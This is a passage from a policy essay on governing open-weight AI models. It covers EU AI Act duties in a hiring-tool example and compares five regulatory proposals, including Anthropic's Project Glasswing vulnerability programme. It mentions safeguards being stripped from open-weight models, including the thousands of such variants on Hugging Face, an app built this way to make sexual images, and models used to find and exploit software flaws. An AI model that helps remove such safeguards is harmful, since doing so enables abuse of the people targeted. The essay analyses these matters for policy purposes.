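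Above the systemic-risk threshold, the original provider has to consider such misuse in its own risk assessment. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee what they would do, which implies that the provider should foresee smaller changes. Below the threshold, neither the original provider nor the person who removes the safeguards has a general duty to assess misuse.

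### One hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a Chinese company trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. It publishes the weights free of charge under a licence that meets the Commission's conditions. A Dutch recruitment company fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations to rank CVs and sells the finished tool to a German employer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the three companies will have these duties:

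1. **The Chinese company** is the provider of a general-purpose model, because offering a free download in the EU counts as putting the model on the EU market. If it uploads the weights to someone else's website, it is still the provider. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but it needs no technical documentation and no representative in the EU.
2. **The recruitment company** is not the model's provider, since it used one three-thousandth of the original computation, not a third. It is the provider of a high-risk system and has all the duties that come with that role, from managing risks to certifying and registering the tool. It must also monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents.
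3. **The employer** is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it rejects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision.

The recruitment company is responsible for a model it did not train and has little information about. The provider of a closed model would have had to supply documentation, but with the open model the company must rely on published material and its own tests. Because it has the weights, it could also look for hidden bias and repair it, as researchers have done with open models, if it employs people who know how.

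Article 25 of the Act may entitle the recruitment company to more help. As amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give. The exemption for people who publish free tools and components does not cover general-purpose models. The amendment also makes breaches punishable by fines.

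Read literally, this would require the Chinese company to sign an agreement with every business that builds a high-risk product on its model, including businesses it has never heard of. That seems inconsistent with exempting the company from writing documentation for those businesses. Publishing weights is arguably different from supplying a model to a particular customer. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify the point.

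If the German employer downloads the model and builds the hiring tool itself, it has both sets of duties, because the Act treats a company that puts a system into service for its own use as a provider. Colorado's new act could leave nobody responsible as developer in the same situation.

The employer may also want to check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, which requires data that privacy law normally protects. The July 2026 amendments allow deployers as well as providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary and if no other data would work. They must delete the data afterwards. This permission eases the conflict between privacy and fairness that Guha and colleagues describe, but it does not require anyone to look for bias.

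If the Chinese company had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead, it would lose the openness exemption and have every duty in the table, including the duty to test the model and reduce its risks. It would have to do most of this before release, when it could still change or withhold the model. Protection against theft would also matter mainly before release, because anyone could download the model for free afterward.

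The recruitment company would receive proper documentation, but its duties would otherwise stay the same. It would become the provider of a model with systemic risk only if its fine-tuning took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as it used. Nothing would change for the employer, and the applicant would have the same rights.

### What applies now

The July 2026 amendments, often called the digital omnibus, left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged but delayed the high-risk rules.

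| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
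| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit; originally August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components of regulated products; originally August 2027 |

The August 2027 deadline comes from the current legal text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. DeepSeek therefore still has several months to write a copyright policy and training summary for V3, which it released in December 2024.

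The European Union delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. These are reasonable grounds, since a company cannot easily certify its compliance without knowing the standard. But while the Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models, job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the Act's main protections. Until then, they depend mostly on existing discrimination and data protection law.

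A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules begin can keep selling the same version without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers.

This gives a recruitment company a reason to launch its tool early and leave it unchanged, even if changes would make it fairer. An open-weight model makes this easier, because the company can keep running the same copy for years. If the company relied on a hosted model, the provider might replace or retire it and force the company to redesign the tool.

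The bans on sexual images, which took effect this week, cover both proliferation and commercial harm. Nobody may sell or publish an AI system intended to make such images. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably produces them without significant technical modification, unless it has adequate safeguards. The app in the first section's example, made by removing an open-weight model's safeguards, is clearly illegal. It is less clear whether the ban covers the company that published the original model, because the ban applies to AI systems and model weights alone may not count as one.

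When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider has to respond. What counts as a reasonable response depends partly on how the provider distributed the system, and the European Union gives open-source release as an example. This is realistic, but it means the law can require less of a provider that publishes a system than of one that hosts it, after the same kind of misuse.

### Where the conflict remains

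The Act avoids much of the conflict between regulating commercial use and limiting proliferation. A bank or recruiter remains subject to the high-risk rules if it switches to a downloaded model, and publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk rules.

The Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate on a home computer may be committing a crime, but the Act's ban on using AI for this does not apply to the teenager. The Act also would not restrict people who leave a regulated companion chatbot and run a model themselves.

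The openness exemption also creates some conflict, though it may harm job applicants more than it helps criminals. When a publisher skips documentation, a criminal gains nothing, but a recruitment company loses information that might have helped it discover why its tool rejects certain people. The law could end the exemption whenever someone builds a high-risk product on the model, but a publisher cannot know what every downloader will do. It would be easier to require a short standard document with every release, covering the model's tests and known faults. This would take most developers little work, although it might discourage volunteers.

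Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, but the exemption releases foreign publishers of open models from appointing a representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact. It can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. However, a company that only gives away weights has less to lose by disobeying than one with European customers, and a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

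By January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the Code of Practice, while xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. These last four have all published influential open-weight models. They still have to obey the Act, and the Commission has indicated that it may be tougher on companies that reject the Code.

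Supervision of the hiring tool would also be divided. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would supervise the Chinese company's model, while national authorities would supervise the recruitment company and the employer. If a German official traced an unfair rejection to a fault in the original model, they would have to involve the AI Office, and the Chinese company might have no documentation to hand over. The July 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of both the model and the system for many products in which the same company, or a related one, makes both. This arrangement suits a company like OpenAI, but it does not help when a recruitment company downloads someone else's model.

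Strict enforcement could reduce the choice of models in Europe. According to the European Commission, a developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU market when it releases a model. If an American recruitment company built that model into a tool and sold it in Europe, the company would become the model's provider. It would have to summarise the training content of a model it had not trained, which might be impossible without the developer's help. Most recruitment companies would choose another model, and European employers could end up sharing fewer suppliers. Anyone willing to ignore the licence could still get the weights from the internet.

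## Proposals for handling both harms at once

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the models inside them. Five other approaches have well-known supporters: keep the most dangerous models out of circulation, regulate only how models are used, give open and closed models the same duties, let safety tests determine how openly a developer may release a model, or build defences that work no matter who has the model. It helps to ask what each approach would do for a hospital network administrator whose systems a criminal is attacking with a downloaded model, and for a job applicant whom a biased screening tool keeps rejecting.

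### Nonproliferation first

*Nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands. The best-known proposal for applying it to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (co-founder of Scale AI). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises its three parts. First, rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Second, the United States would use AI to become more competitive. Third, it would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by controlling chips, securing model weights and using technical means to prevent misuse.

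The strategy would still let companies sell access to hosted models, but it would burden people who need the weights, such as researchers looking for hidden bias or hospitals that keep patient records on their own computers. The argument for accepting this burden is that, unlike a bad hiring tool, a model that helps terrorists start a pandemic cannot be withdrawn once its weights are released.

It is much harder to see how one country could make the policy work. Hatz's review discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of nuclear technology. On one account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later nonproliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers saw an advantage in limiting the spread of weapons. As long as China's government encourages open release, an American restriction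 would mostly remove American models from circulation.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes putting controls in the chips instead. Chips with tamper-resistant security modules would keep signed records of large training runs and tie the most capable models to registered installations, so nobody could secretly run extra copies. The chips would also restrict their own capabilities if the owner stopped checking in with a licensing authority. This could preserve wide access to weights while limiting unsupervised use, but older chips without the modules would remain in service for years, and a few manufacturers would have to cooperate.

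Nonproliferation might give the hospital more time to prepare. It would do nothing for the job applicant.

### Regulating only uses

Howard's recommendation to regulate deployment and leave release alone would do the reverse. The applicant would have the same rights whether the employer used a hosted or a downloaded model. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* makes a similar case with the example of a non-profit that builds an image generator. A law that regulates development would require the non-profit to get a licence before anyone has done anything harmful, while a law that regulates deployment would shift responsibility to whoever uses the generator.

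An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, objects that governments don't regulate other dangerous technologies this way. In aviation, the regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites. If anything, AI is harder to regulate than aviation, since an aviation regulator can still ground a faulty aircraft after approving it.

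Those who would regulate only the uses of AI can reply that hacking is already a crime and that the police already deal with criminals who use ordinary software. This is reasonable for small frauds, but prosecution comes too late to protect patients when an attack shuts down a hospital.

### Equal duties for open and closed models

David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta and teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the law to make no exception for open release. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, explains that he began by looking for rules specific to open models and found that nearly all of them made sense for closed models too. His proposals include:

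- registration and licensing of higher-risk models
- independent audits
- access for vetted researchers before release
- liability for developers when people misuse their models in reasonably foreseeable ways
- liability for developers and deployers who are negligent.

A model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several tests, such as using more than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100,000 to train, or having more than 10 billion parameters (its weights). DeepSeek's V3 is far below California's compute threshold but would qualify on both cost and size. A lender's small scoring model would not qualify, although Harris's rule on negligence could still apply to the lender.

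The same duties can affect developers very differently, since a developer that publishes its weights loses most of its control over the model. Harris acknowledges that closed developers would find compliance much easier, but attributes this to the nature of open models rather than to unfairness in the rules.

Harris also called for a pause in open releases until developers met the new requirements and removing a model's safeguards was nearly as hard as training a similar model. Three years later, no method reliably ensures that safeguards are that hard to remove. A pause on those terms would still be in force, so it would amount to an indefinite ban on new open releases. Harris can defend such a ban if the danger is great enough, but calling it "equal treatment" is misleading.

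By contrast, MacCarthy (2026) observes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. If so, the government is reviewing only closed models, which are easier to correct after release.

### Liability for distributors

Most people get open models from a model-sharing website such as Hugging Face or rent them from a cloud company, rather than going directly to the developer. Harris wants these distributors to bear some liability when people misuse the models they host, and to collect documentation on safety, fairness and ethics before they offer a model.

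One of his examples is GPT-4chan, an open model fine-tuned on posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for hate speech. Hugging Face removed the model only after it had been downloaded more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere. If distributors were liable, Hugging Face would have had a reason to examine the model before anyone downloaded it.

Casual misuse could fall a good deal if large websites stopped offering models with their safeguards removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. A teenager who wants to make a sexual image of a classmate probably depends on a ready-made tool of this kind, and would find it harder to get one if large websites didn't offer them.

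*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports liability for commercial distributors but accepts that this does not deal with non-commercial misuse. A determined criminal could get a model without going through those distributors. NTIA, the US agency that studied open weights in 2024, notes that people who have downloaded a model can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to sue.

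The drawbacks of holding model distributors liable depend on how a legislature writes the rule. Hugging Face hosts too many models to examine each one closely. If it were liable for every foreseeable misuse, it might remove any unfamiliar model, including those that researchers use to study bias. A narrower rule could make a distributor liable only if it ignored a specific warning or promoted a model as having no safeguards.

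The documentation requirement would also help with commercial harm. The Dutch recruitment company in the EU example had little information about the Chinese model inside its hiring tool. A distributor could refuse to list that model until its developer supplied a short account of its tests and known faults.

### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want a model's openness to depend on its tested risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose roughly this arrangement:

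1. AI safety institutes work with specialists in fields such as biology to define threats, tests and risk thresholds.
2. Developers assess each model against these standards before release.
3. Models below the thresholds, which would be most of them, can remain open.
4. If a model exceeds a threshold but would be valuable to science, only verified researchers may download it. Others can work with it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights.
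5. Some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

OpenAI did something similar on its own before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. It fine-tuned them to perform malicious tasks, tested the fine-tuned versions, and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI had no outside oversight and that its baseline, existing models, keeps changing.

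Tiered release therefore has the same international problem as nonproliferation, but it needs a smaller agreement because countries would have to restrict only the few models that fail the tests. Countries may find it hard to agree even on the tests. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, that examined different kinds of AI and differed greatly in urgency.

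The tier for verified researchers looks like the weakest part. Özcan and colleagues compare it to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which screen the researchers who use them. But Meta's LLaMA leaked from such a group of approved applicants. A sandbox is safer because the developer keeps the weights, though it may not suit every experiment.

Tiers would change little for the job applicant, since the safety tests would not cover fairness in hiring. However, unlike a broad restriction, tiers would leave most models open to outside scrutiny.

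### Resilience

*Resilience* is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues for this approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote it in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures.

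Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- **It is precautionary.** It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has happened.
- **It restricts people who are not directly responsible.** A limit on releases burdens the developer, not the criminal who misuses the model.
- **It bypasses normal government.** Officials rely on emergency declarations or executive orders instead of legislation.

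These marks are matters of degree, and an intervention that has more of them needs a stronger justification. By this standard, California's SB 1047 had the first two marks but not the third, since the legislature passed it in the usual way. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as modest and voluntary testing before release as milder still. They say such testing could help defenders if governments do it well.

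Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and they work only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. To make a restriction last, governments might have to limit open models, then customers' access to hosted ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences.

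Kapoor and Narayanan would spread the defences across society. Against cyberattacks, they propose:

- using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems, as technology companies already do with their own
- paying outside experts to find and report flaws in a much wider range of systems.

Against biological attacks, they propose:

- better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials
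- using AI to identify the most dangerous new compounds
- tracking who obtains dangerous materials
- asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the other defences.

The biological measures would also stop an attacker who never used AI. The cyber measures would help the hospital directly, and none of them requires anyone to withhold a model. They would not help the job applicant, but they do not rule out regulating hiring or reduce the choice of models.

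Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can order a few companies to stop doing something. They think officials should get better at ordinary policymaking. This is sensible advice, but the hospital cannot rely on that improvement happening this year.

### Thompson's view and the problem of timing

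According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson agrees with them that AI has changed the labour market slowly. He disagrees with them on safety because he thinks AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect. In his view, this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he leaves those regulations vague. They ask whether supporters would restrict open models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. These are fair questions, but they do not answer his point about surprise. It is hard to build a specific defence against an ability nobody has foreseen, while a developer that tests a model before release has a chance to find the ability first.

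Timing is a more serious problem for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it. They also point out that attackers can skip this process. But a school or hospital that wants to use AI for defence usually has to go through it, so the slow adoption that protects workers leaves these organisations exposed.

They offer some reassurance from the history of *fuzzers*, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders. But newer AI models can also find flaws that fuzzers miss and turn them into attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

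If defences take years to build and capabilities spread within months, resilience alone is not enough. One compromise is to withhold a dangerous model from general release for a while and let defenders use it first, which Anthropic tried in 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April. The company had decided against a general release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. At the start, Anthropic warned that defending the world's software "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months.

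The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

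The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic would not release details and that almost none of the reported flaws had a fix.

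Anthropic also did its own scanning of open-source software, and these results are easier to examine. The table gives Anthropic's figures for 2 November, as Cornelißen (2026) reports them in *Glasswing*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376, of which 94.2 per cent were real |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed after the report | 629 |
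| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, chose the least favourable numbers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 37,966 findings include every flaw Claude suggested, before anyone had checked them. A fairer comparison is 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports, or about 12 per cent.

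VulnCheck also says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. That is correct for the ledger, but the wider count rose from 421 to 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figure of 421.

Even on the more favourable count, maintainers were making only about 100 fixes a month, and at that rate the other 4,458 reports would take nearly four years to clear. The real wait may be shorter, because some reports are duplicates or describe faults that maintainers decide not to fix. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a sample of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

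The Chinese open-weight model in the House committees' report roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks after about five months, not four years. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months, so at least one arrived sooner.

Glasswing therefore gave its partners a head start, especially those with enough engineers to repair their own software. It helped open-source projects much less, because their maintainers could not fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Only about 200 organisations had access by June, although Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Nobody has shown how many attacks the programme prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but this could be because the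 flaws were unimportant or because the fixes came in time.

The head start also had a commercial side, because a private company chose which banks and software firms could protect themselves first. In October, Anthropic opened applications more widely and created three levels of access. In a test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with defensive access, and none for approved security testers.

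### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | Effect on proliferation harm | Effect on commercial harm | Who bears the cost | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation first | Delays access to the most dangerous models | No direct benefit; less scrutiny and choice if the limits are broad | Open developers, and the researchers and companies that need weights | Leading AI countries cooperate, and defenders use the delay |
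| Regulate uses only | Little, because criminals ignore the rules | Protects applicants, borrowers and patients directly | Deployers, and victims of misuse | Regulators can find the users who do the most harm |
| Equal duties | Large for new models, if countries enforce the duties | Useful where the duties cover bias, negligence and documentation | Mostly open developers and distributors | Open developers can comply, or the public accepts a near-ban |
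| Tiered release | Limits access to models that fail safety tests | Little direct benefit; most models stay open to scrutiny | Developers of the most capable models, testers, and users without access | Tests detect dangers before release, and other countries use similar tiers |
| Resilience | Reduces the damage, whoever has the model | No direct benefit, and no loss of open models | Taxpayers and the organisations that need protection | Defences are ready before attacks become common |

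A government can combine several of these proposals. Rules on hiring and lending are compatible with all five, and resilience makes any delay more valuable. The firmest disagreement is over whether a developer should ever need permission to publish weights. Howard would say no, while Harris would require it for at least some models, as would Özcan and colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan would want much stronger justification than they have seen so far.
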